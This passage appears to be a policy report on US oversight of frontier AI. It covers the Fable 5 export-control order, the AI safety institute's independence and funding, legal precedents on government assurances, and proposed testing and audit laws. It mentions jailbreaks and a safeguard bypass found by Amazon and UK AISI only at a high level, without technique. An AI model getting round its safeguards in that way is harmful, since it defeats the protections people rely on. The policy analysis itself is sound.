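The simplest explanation is that officials learned something new, since Amazon's report arrived after June 9 and the order followed within about a day. But Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable and that UK AISI was making progress on a universal one. Officials who had read the launch post could hardly have been surprised that a narrower bypass existed, though they may not have expected Amazon to find it so quickly.

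Officials may also have held Fable to a different standard from the one Anthropic's testers used. The testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks. According to press accounts in June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos, which would explain why officials ignored similar weaknesses in those models. But the government lifted the controls after a fix that blocks one technique most of the time, so it either never required perfect safeguards or dropped that demand.

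The evidence for poor coordination is also strong. If the company's sources are right, officials knew the launch date and raised no objection, then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model. The executive order on frontier models was ten days old when Lutnick sent his letter, and its framework did not yet exist. Fox Business' sources say officials had told Anthropic to treat this launch as the order's first test case, but nobody had yet written the criteria for passing.

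It is harder to assess whether Anthropic's wider conflict with the administration played a part. The company was already suing over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. eWeek reports that a federal judge wrote in March that the record in that dispute supported an inference of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but that an appeals court sided with the government in April. Sacks denied any connection with the export controls. His denial is supported by the fact that the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and that the government soon asked OpenAI to restrict its new model as well. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order after its models were already out.

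A narrower dispute, over who would get access to Mythos, probably mattered more. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after officials asked, a source close to it said. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, denied any links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

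If that report is right, Amazon's finding triggered a decision that part of the government already wanted. This explanation fits the evidence better than any of the others alone, because it accounts for the speed of the order, the inclusion of Mythos 5 (which Amazon had not complained about), and a legal basis that concerned foreign military intelligence more than jailbreaks. However, it depends heavily on anonymous sources.

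On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick who had evaluated the models, when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The answers would do much to show how far the directive was based on new evidence rather than old grievances.

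The Fable 5 case disproves the belief that a model is safe from removal once the government has helped test it and let the launch date pass. Even if the open questions were answered, this one case could not show how often such removals will happen, because Anthropic had unusually bad relations with the administration and a model that officials considered uniquely dangerous. It also does not show that cooperation was useless. Anthropic had worked with the US institute for nearly two years, and CAISI's researchers were present when the talks began on June 15. A developer without that relationship might have waited much longer than 18 days.

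## The independence, staffing and openness of the US institute

When the US institute's scientists conclude that a model's safeguards are strong, the developer can rely on that conclusion only if the institute is free to state it and will stand by it when another office disagrees. During 2026 the institute lost two directors, stopped publishing its evaluations and came under closer White House direction, so a developer has reason to doubt that either condition holds.

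The scientists' competence is less in doubt. Transformer wrote in July that the institute was known for having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Two people familiar with the institute said it was still testing frontier models, as it had under President Biden.

### Three heads between April and July

The 2025 renaming changed the institute's stated purpose more than its daily work, and officials still disagree about what that work should be. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in early 2026 that the institute should focus on standards, because that is "what NIST is really good at". At the same hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill on the institute, called its model evaluations essential,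 according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director. He had moved across the country for the job, and the White House forced him out after four days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The worry had some basis, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Some officials thought the real cause was the administration's feud with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

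Chris Fall took over from Burns and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman was also new to NIST, which had announced his confirmation on July 6, about two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026). He was still doing both jobs in early November.

A developer that opened talks in April about an August launch could have dealt with three heads of the institute before releasing the model. Its engineers may have worked with the same testers throughout, so the technical work need not have suffered. But the developer can't rely much on a director's informal assurance if the director leaves before the launch, because the successor may not know about it.

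### The halt to publication

The institute's public record began to shrink in May. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Commerce Department's announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI had disappeared by May 11, six days after it went up. The Journal later reported that White House officials had told the institute to take it down while they finished the June executive order. Nothing suggests that the agreements lapsed.

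Within about a week of the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Testing continued internally.

Officials finished the order's framework by August 1, but on November 8 the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing, so the halt may not be as temporary as it sounds. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The halt was not quite total, since the American and British institutes' joint July finding on China's Kimi K3 is public. Either officials made an exception for a Chinese model or the British side released the finding.

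Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US institute. The US institute may have found nothing that UK AISI had missed, or it may have asked the companies not to publish its findings, but customers can't tell which from the cards.

### The move towards the White House

On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to a senior Commerce official cited by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the institute. That would be around April, when Burns lost his job. If the official is right, this explains how Cairncross could give orders in June to a unit in another department,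 and the October plan mostly made an existing arrangement more visible.

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cites two former government officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change, but they do not establish whether the three officials have moved or how many of their colleagues now take instructions from the White House.

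The informality of this arrangement may be what matters most to a developer. A written order would presumably specify who can instruct the testers and who signs their conclusions. Without one, a developer that gets an encouraging email from the institute cannot tell whether it reflects the view of Raman, of Cairncross or only of the scientist who sent it.

### Who can overrule whom

No statute defines the institute's job, so its influence depends on who its superiors are and whether they listen. The June order didn't help because, as the Center for AI Safety points out, it divided model testing among security agencies instead of giving the institute the central role. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order created a new group to do what the institute was already doing.

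| Body | Its part in frontier AI | What it can do to a release | Its hold over the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | Tests models and advises | Nothing directly | |
| Commerce Secretary | Heads the department that contains NIST and the export control bureau | Require an export licence, as with Fable 5 | Can redirect its work and its staff |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Runs export controls | Require an export licence | None, but it need not follow the institute's findings |
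| NSA | Decides which models are covered | Start special handling, with no veto under the June order | None, but it can designate a model whatever the institute finds |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Handles the lists of trusted partners | Affect which customers get early access | Told it to stop publishing, and its head reportedly co-manages it |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy | No power announced | No power announced |

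Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the newest of these, the Super Intelligence Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, so none is in the institute's chain of command.

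The force's announced job is to coordinate agencies and talk to industry and the public, but its members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can pursue companies that deceive customers, and Michael works for the department that designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that on November 5 the Justice Department added a task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI.

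In practice, formal rank has mattered less than access to the president. When the government took Fable 5 offline in June, Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, but Transformer concludes that his office's tests had little influence on the decision. Lutnick signed the order, and Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an official at the National Economic Council pushed for terms more favorable to industry. Bessent has no authority over the Commerce Department, yet he seems to have influenced the outcome more than the department's own testers did.

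### Money and staff

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That is the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although the models and the number of partner companies have grown. Transformer puts this year's total nearer $15 million, because the institute also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

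The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says the British budget is almost six times as large. The loan explains most of the difference. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both estimates imply a British budget of somewhere over $80 million a year. Transformer adds that UK AISI has more than three times the staff, so it can spend up to nearly twice as much per employee, which pays for computing power and better salaries.

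The institute had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If it did all of them in the 20 months after the first agreements and spent its entire appropriation on them, the average cost was about $400,000. The true average must be lower, since the institute also spends money on writing guidelines and studying foreign models.

The institute's workload since then has been heavy. Between early June and early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched at least seven models that this kind of testing might cover: Fable 5 (counted together with Mythos 5), GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Testing seven models one at a time, for three weeks each, would take 21 weeks, but the period lasted only about 17. The institute would have had to test several at once or skip some, even without counting models from xAI, Microsoft or China.

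Agents make each test slower. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only whether an agent had, for example, booked the right flight. To notice a serious mistake along the way, they have to examine every step the agent took.

The institute's budget understates the resources the government can bring to a test, because evaluators from other agencies also take part. Developers contribute too. For example, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government testing when Fable 5 returned. This help is useful, but a tester that needs a developer's computers to test its model is less independent than one with its own.

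Industry also lobbies for the institute. OpenAI called in June for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised its ability to run sophisticated tests. OpenAI may well be right, but it may also be acting in its own interest. Analysts told the Journal that the June order could complicate companies' release plans if they came to worry that national security officials would slow their launches. A developer with that worry would probably prefer a civilian tester that has no power to block a release.

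Kratsios agreed in July that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources". He told Obernolte that the government struggles to recruit experts whom companies would pay much more, and suggested hiring them for limited "tours of duty". This could bring in good people, but many would come from the companies whose models they test. Such appointments can end quickly, as Burns's did after four days.

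### What closeness to the White House would change

Supporters of the new arrangement have a reasonable case. A White House official said the three officials were moved because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and the Fable 5 affair showed how bad coordination could be. If the institute's senior staff had been working near Cairncross, somebody might have asked them how serious Amazon's bypass was before Lutnick's letter went out. Some people told the Associated Press that the move might also give the institute more prominence and money.

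The argument against having testers work for political appointees is that they would have more reason to slant the results. Critics quoted in the report worry that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry. Anthropic might worry instead that officials would overstate findings against it. For example, testers might find the same jailbreak in two models, one from a company that has just signed an accord at the White House and one from a company that is suing the Pentagon. A civil servant at NIST would have little reason to describe the two findings differently, but a White House aide might.

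Both sides could be right, because they are concerned with different kinds of reliability. A view that Cairncross has cleared is probably a better guide to what the government will do soon, but a worse guide to how safe the model is. A developer about to launch may care more about what the government will do, while its customers need to know about the safeguards.

Even the political benefit may not last long. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led AI policy at the White House when Trump's second term began, stepped down in 2026. An understanding with Kratsios or Cairncross could end just as quickly, but a technical report remains useful after its authors have left.

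### Secrecy and proof

Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Companies may also share more with testers who won't publish every embarrassing result.

But secrecy deprives a developer of the evidence it would most like to have. If the institute's tests go well, only the developer can say so, and outsiders have to take its word, as they did when Anthropic described the institute's view of Fable 5's safeguards. A published report would also make it harder for officials to change their position quietly, because if they later called the model dangerous, they would have to explain what had changed.

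Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, argues in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". He thinks the choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the new force treats model safety as a national security matter and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His argument for openness is strongest for results that would not help an attacker. UK AISI publishes hacking results for named models but keeps its biology findings private, which suggests that a government can protect dangerous details without withholding everything.

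The halt also makes the institute's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asks what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms. Those firms can't fully replace government testing, since a developer can limit their access or stop using them. But if they can publish and the institute can't, customers may come to treat the private reports as the main evidence.

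### Bills to put the institute into law

Several bills would strengthen the institute. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026. It would write the institute into law and make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but that version went no further.

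FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft, released on June 4 by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for the institute for three years. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. On June 25, the House Science Committee unanimously approved the one on the institute, the AI Security and Innovation Act, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

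Obernolte himself called that amount "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the institute could hire, then withdrew both. He said publicly that nobody yet knew the right figures. Transformer's sources attributed the funding level to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

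The bill would also rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to other departments, including Energy, which has its own national security laboratories. They see a possible conflict between the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth and the institute's concern with safety.

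A statute would make it harder for a secretary to abolish the institute or quietly give its work to someone else. It would do less for a developer worried that other agencies will overrule the institute, because the bill denies the director any enforcement power, and the NSA and the export control bureau could still disregard the institute's findings. A statute also would not have protected Burns unless it limited the White House's power to remove a director.

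None of the House bills had reached the floor by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs as eager to investigate. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts subpoenas and expects the chairs to ask how the institute's mission has changed, what evaluations it is doing and whether the departures have damaged its independence. Congress could therefore force the disclosure of some evaluations that the White House has kept private, including results that a developer had expected nobody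 else to read.

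## What institute testing counts for in law, and proposals to change it

Suppose a scientist at the US institute emails a developer to say that tests of its model went well. The developer releases the model, and a month later the Commerce Department orders it offline. The developer's lawyers would probably try to hold the government to the scientist's words, but American law gives them few grounds for doing so.

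### When an official's word binds the government

In disputes between private parties, a court may stop someone from going back on a statement if another person reasonably relied on it and would be harmed by the reversal. Lawyers call this estoppel. For example, a landlord who tells a tenant she can pay a week late may be unable to evict her for doing so.

In Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered whether the federal government is bound in the same way. A nonprofit that nursed patients at home wanted to claim some salaries from Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, although another federal grant was already paying them. The Medicare manager at Travelers, the insurance company that handled the nonprofit's claims for the government, told it several times that it could, but never in writing. The nonprofit's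 annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. The government then decided that the advice was wrong and asked for $71,480 back.

The Court sided with the government. The nonprofit had lost only money it was never entitled to, and it had relied on Travelers, which it knew was a "mere conduit" with no power to decide policy, instead of asking the department in charge. The justices also trusted oral advice less than written advice, because an official who has to write an answer down will think harder about it, and other people can check it.

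In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a man who had relied on written government advice. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing it. The specialist described a rule that Congress had already changed and gave him an out-of-date official form. Relying on this advice, Richmond worked overtime in 1986 and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. The Court held that an official's mistake cannot entitle anyone to public money that a statute denies. An administrative board had also noted that Richmond's advisers worked for the Navy, while a different agency ran the pensions. A developer that relies on a NIST scientist's word about export controls makes much the same mistake.

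The Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel*, an archived manual page for government lawyers, gives the general rule that estoppel cannot stop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even when private parties suffer. When the department wrote the page, the Supreme Court had never ruled otherwise.

But the U.S. Supreme Court has never completely ruled out estoppel against the government. It was reluctant to do so in Heckler because citizens have an interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. The holding in Richmond also covers only claims for public money, so it leaves the question open for a developer that wants its model back online, not money. Such a developer's chances would still be poor, since by 1990 the Court had reversed every lower court finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

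### The developer's email

The developer in the example has a stronger case than the nonprofit in one respect, because it was free to sell its model on the day it launched, while the nonprofit had no right to the money it spent. The Court accepted in Heckler that losing something one was entitled to is a real harm.

The rest of the claim is weak. The institute has no authority over export licences, so the scientist had even less authority on that question than Travelers had on Medicare, since Travelers was at least the official channel for Medicare questions. The statement "The tests went well" is only about the tests, so it can be true even if the Commerce Department orders the model offline for some other reason. The developer would also have to show that the email changed what it did, and a company already committed to its launch date would probably have gone ahead anyway.

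A signed letter from the Commerce Secretary would be better than an assurance from the institute because the Secretary, unlike the institute, controls export licences. The Supreme Court held in 1813 that an agent's mistaken statements bind the government only if they were clearly within the agent's authority. But even formal written views offer limited assurance. The export control office's published opinions on cloud software suggested that access to Fable 5 would not need a licence, but the Secretary restricted it anyway.

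The rule benefits developers, even though it seems harsh. The justices in *Richmond* worried that agencies would give less advice if that advice bound the government. If every friendly email from the institute could prevent a later order, government lawyers would want to read each one before it was sent, and a scientist who found a jailbreak on Friday might not be allowed to tell the developer until the following week.

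If someone harmed by the model sues the developer for negligence, the developer can still offer the institute's email about good results as evidence that it took reasonable care. The person suing can use any warnings from the institute as evidence of negligence.

### What formal approval can do

American medical device law shows, by analogy, what a government would have to provide before a company could rely on its review in court. The device statute itself does not apply to general AI models, and a court would start from whatever Congress had written about AI.

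*Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case, began when a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. The patient and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law for a faulty design and label, among other things. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, and a 1976 statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements to federal ones for a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the Court ruled eight to one that a damages claim under state law counts as such a requirement, so the couple's claims failed.

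Twelve years earlier, the manufacturer had made a similar argument about a pacemaker part and lost. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the part had reached the market through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance. The FDA had found only that it was "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale, and had told the company not to treat that finding as an endorsement of the part's safety. When the pacemaker failed, its user needed emergency surgery. The U.S. Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had never decided whether the part was safe.

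| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance | Institute testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average official time | 1,200 hours | 20 hours | Not public |
| What officials decide | Whether there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Whether the device is equivalent to an older one | Nothing about release |
| Later changes | Need permission if they affect safety or effectiveness | The device must stay equivalent | Up to the developer |
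| Effect on state damages claims | Bars many of them | Did not bar the claims in Lohr | None |

Institute testing counts for less in law than even FDA clearance, the lighter route, because clearance at least gives a company legal permission to sell. In 2024 the institutes told readers not to take their results as showing that a model was fit for release, a disclaimer that closely resembles the FDA's warning in Lohr.

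More hours of testing would not change this. If the US institute spent the FDA's 1,200 hours on each of the seven models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched between June and early October 2026, it would need 8,400 hours, less than a year's work for five full-time staff. The testing would actually take longer, because the FDA mostly reviews manufacturers' studies while the institute runs its own tests, but a government could still pay for it. AI testing lacks an agreed standard, an official decision that the model meets it, and a statute giving that decision legal effect.

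AI developers might not like the terms that device makers accept. A manufacturer with premarket approval needs new approval before it changes anything that affects safety, and AI developers change their models and safeguards all the time. Approval also doesn't protect a manufacturer from the government itself. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Riegel that the FDA may withdraw approval on the basis of new data, and must do so if it finds the device unsafe. Even a developer with the strongest possible certificate could therefore lose its market after a discovery like Amazon's.

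The full route is also rarely used. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the lighter process and gave premarket approval to 32. If Congress created two routes for AI, most developers would probably try to show that their new model was much like the old one.

### Duties in Europe and the American states

A test by an institute does not fulfil a developer's duties under the EU's AI Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. UK AISI could plausibly be one of them if its tests covered the right risks. The developer would still have to do its own assessment, and the EU's AI Office would decide whether the combined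 work was adequate. Classified American results would be of little use for this because the developer probably couldn't share them with the AI Office.

The state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, to summarise their risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. A developer can include an institute's test in that summary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Illinois's SB 315 relies on private auditors. An audit normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, which a government test of one model can't establish.

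Congress may add a national version through the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July. It would require developers to publish the results of their risk assessments by launch and to disclose how far third parties took part. It would also forbid them to knowingly create a false impression about any of this, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A developer that wrote "approved by the government" after an informal test could therefore be fined heavily, unless it had made the statement in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

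The bill's effect on state law is in dispute. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. BillTrack50 notes that states would keep their authority over areas such as consumer protection. In November one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under her version, a developer that satisfied the federal rules would still have to check each state's. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

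### Keeping testing voluntary

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it adapts faster than regulation. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the first regulations, and large developers would have at least a year to publish a policy that complies with them. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so the regulations could be out of date before anyone had to follow them. An institute with no regulations to amend can replace its tests much sooner. Engineers may also speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them.

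The main objection is that a voluntary system depends on every developer choosing to take part, including one that has something to hide. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors a bill for compulsory reviews, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. A second objection, from the developers' side, is that officials who have no legal procedure for stopping a release may use a power that Congress wrote for something else, on a few hours' notice and without giving reasons, as in the Fable 5 case.

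### A statute with the power to block

For that reason, some developers now ask for regulation. Anthropic said in June, while its models were offline, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Both companies also have commercial reasons to want regulation, since large developers can afford to comply more easily than small ones, and one national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty state rules.

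Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, would require the NSA to review a model before its release. MeriTalk reports that the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, and that developers would have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would need a new review after each substantial modification. A review could last up to 60 days, so a developer that substantially modified its model every two months could have it under review all the time.

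The FRONTIER Act would instead let developers launch first. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

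In the Fable 5 case, the minor software flaws in Amazon's report seem to fall far short of the definition's billion dollars of damage, although the government might have argued that the same bypass would work on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could find the same flaws. The definition supports this defence because it covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". But a separate exclusion for information that is already public applies only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Lawyers could disagree about which clause decides the matter, but they would at least have a published text to work from.

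Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and it covers operators who offer such a system to others only if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model might therefore not be covered on launch day, when officials know least about it, depending on how courts define a "system". The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in a test.

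The strongest argument against a blocking power is that officials would have to use it with the tests that now exist. Officials may block too much, because they will face a hearing in Congress if they wrongly let a dangerous model through but will mostly just annoy the developer if they wrongly hold back a safe one. They may also favour friendly companies. A new power would not automatically replace the old ones, so unless Congress limited export controls at the same time, a developer that had passed the new review could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got.

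### A legal shield for models that pass

Congress could instead protect developers from lawsuits when their models pass a test, as it did for device makers. The best argument for this is that it would give developers a reason to seek out demanding tests. At present, a developer that lets the institute test its model may learn about a flaw that a plaintiff's lawyer later uses against it, and it gets no legal benefit if the testers find nothing.

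The objection is that a liability shield moves the cost of an undiscovered flaw from the developer to the people harmed. Suppose a model has passed its tests but still has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $20 million. If a further safeguard costing $5 million would halve that chance, the developer should add it, because it would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A developer that has to pay for the damage has a financial reason to add the safeguard, while a fully shielded developer would save $5 million by leaving it out.

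Weaker legal protection would avoid some of this. Passing the tests could create a presumption that the developer had been careful, which an injured person could overturn by showing that the developer knew of a flaw or had changed the model after the tests. The protection could also expire after a year or after any major update.

Several current proposals would increase developers' liability instead. Crowell & Moring list the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants AI liability rules and wants the government to have the power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

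A shield against lawsuits would not have helped Anthropic in June, when its problem was an order from the Commerce Secretary. To guard against such orders, a developer would want Congress to limit the government's power to issue them, for example by requiring new evidence, a written explanation and a few days' notice before officials could withdraw a model they had already tested. Congress would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, which officials would then invoke in most cases.

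### Private auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, relies on auditors from outside government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

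Private auditors could add capacity quickly, since they can pay higher salaries than the government can. They could also work across borders, which would spare a developer some of the repeated testing by several governments.

But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair, because a developer that dislikes one auditor's report can hire another firm the next year, and auditors know this. Gottheimer adds that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

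The FRONTIER Act is meant to address some of these problems. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety policies. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the developer's protections were adequate and send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

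Under the bill, the department must revoke a verifying organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record every doubt, but they may recommend so many fixes that developers can't tell which ones matter.

The bill also sets something close to a pass mark, under which a developer's protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA applies a similar test to devices. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions, because nobody has a reliable estimate of either the benefits or the risk. Reports every six months are also too infrequent for the pace of launches. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 within three months. The verifier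 would keep monitoring between reports, but a customer deciding whether to buy the second of those models might have no new report to consult.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would create a government process, led by NIST, to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring. Verification would require a standard for models to meet. NIST has long experience writing standards, but it does not yet have one for deciding whether a frontier model is fit for release.

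### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator would work alongside the developer's staff for months and could watch a model during training and internal use.

Placing evaluators inside the company could solve some problems that a test before launch cannot. The July breaches happened while models were still inside their developers' testing systems, and an on-site evaluator might have noticed the open internet connection. She would also see which version the company releases and whether it made the fixes it promised. She would not have to fit her work into the last three weeks before a launch.

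An embedded evaluator may come to see things as her hosts do. Someone who eats lunch with the engineers every day may find it hard to write that their project should stop. American bank supervisors run the same risk when they station examiners in large banks, but those examiners can call on a regulator with legal powers. An AI evaluator embedded under a voluntary pledge could only report what she saw, and the company could end the arrangement. Her independence would therefore depend largely on who pays her and whether she can publish or go to the government without the company's consent. Her presence would not bind the government either, and if she told the developer that everything looked fine, that would count for even less in court than the institute scientist's email.

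### Where the supporters of these proposals disagree

Much of the dispute is about whether the tests are good enough to carry legal weight. The evidence so far suggests that failures deserve more weight than passes. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed that the model's safeguards could be bypassed, regardless of any other findings, while the long, clean bug bounty on Fable 5 did not rule out the narrower bypass that Amazon found soon after launch. A law could therefore let a bad result delay a launch without letting a good one block a lawsuit. Developers would object that they bear all the risk of being tested and gain nothing by passing.

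People also disagree about who should bear the burden when somebody finds a flaw after launch. Anthropic argued in June that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product, which means that users and the public remain exposed to the flaw while the company repairs it. The Commerce Department put the burden on Anthropic and its customers, who lost both models for up to 18 days. A shield would put it on whoever the flaw harms. It seems reasonable to let the answer depend on how much harm the flaw could do and whether the developer can still fix the model. The case for stopping a release in advance is therefore much stronger for open models, which the administration's framework reportedly exempts.

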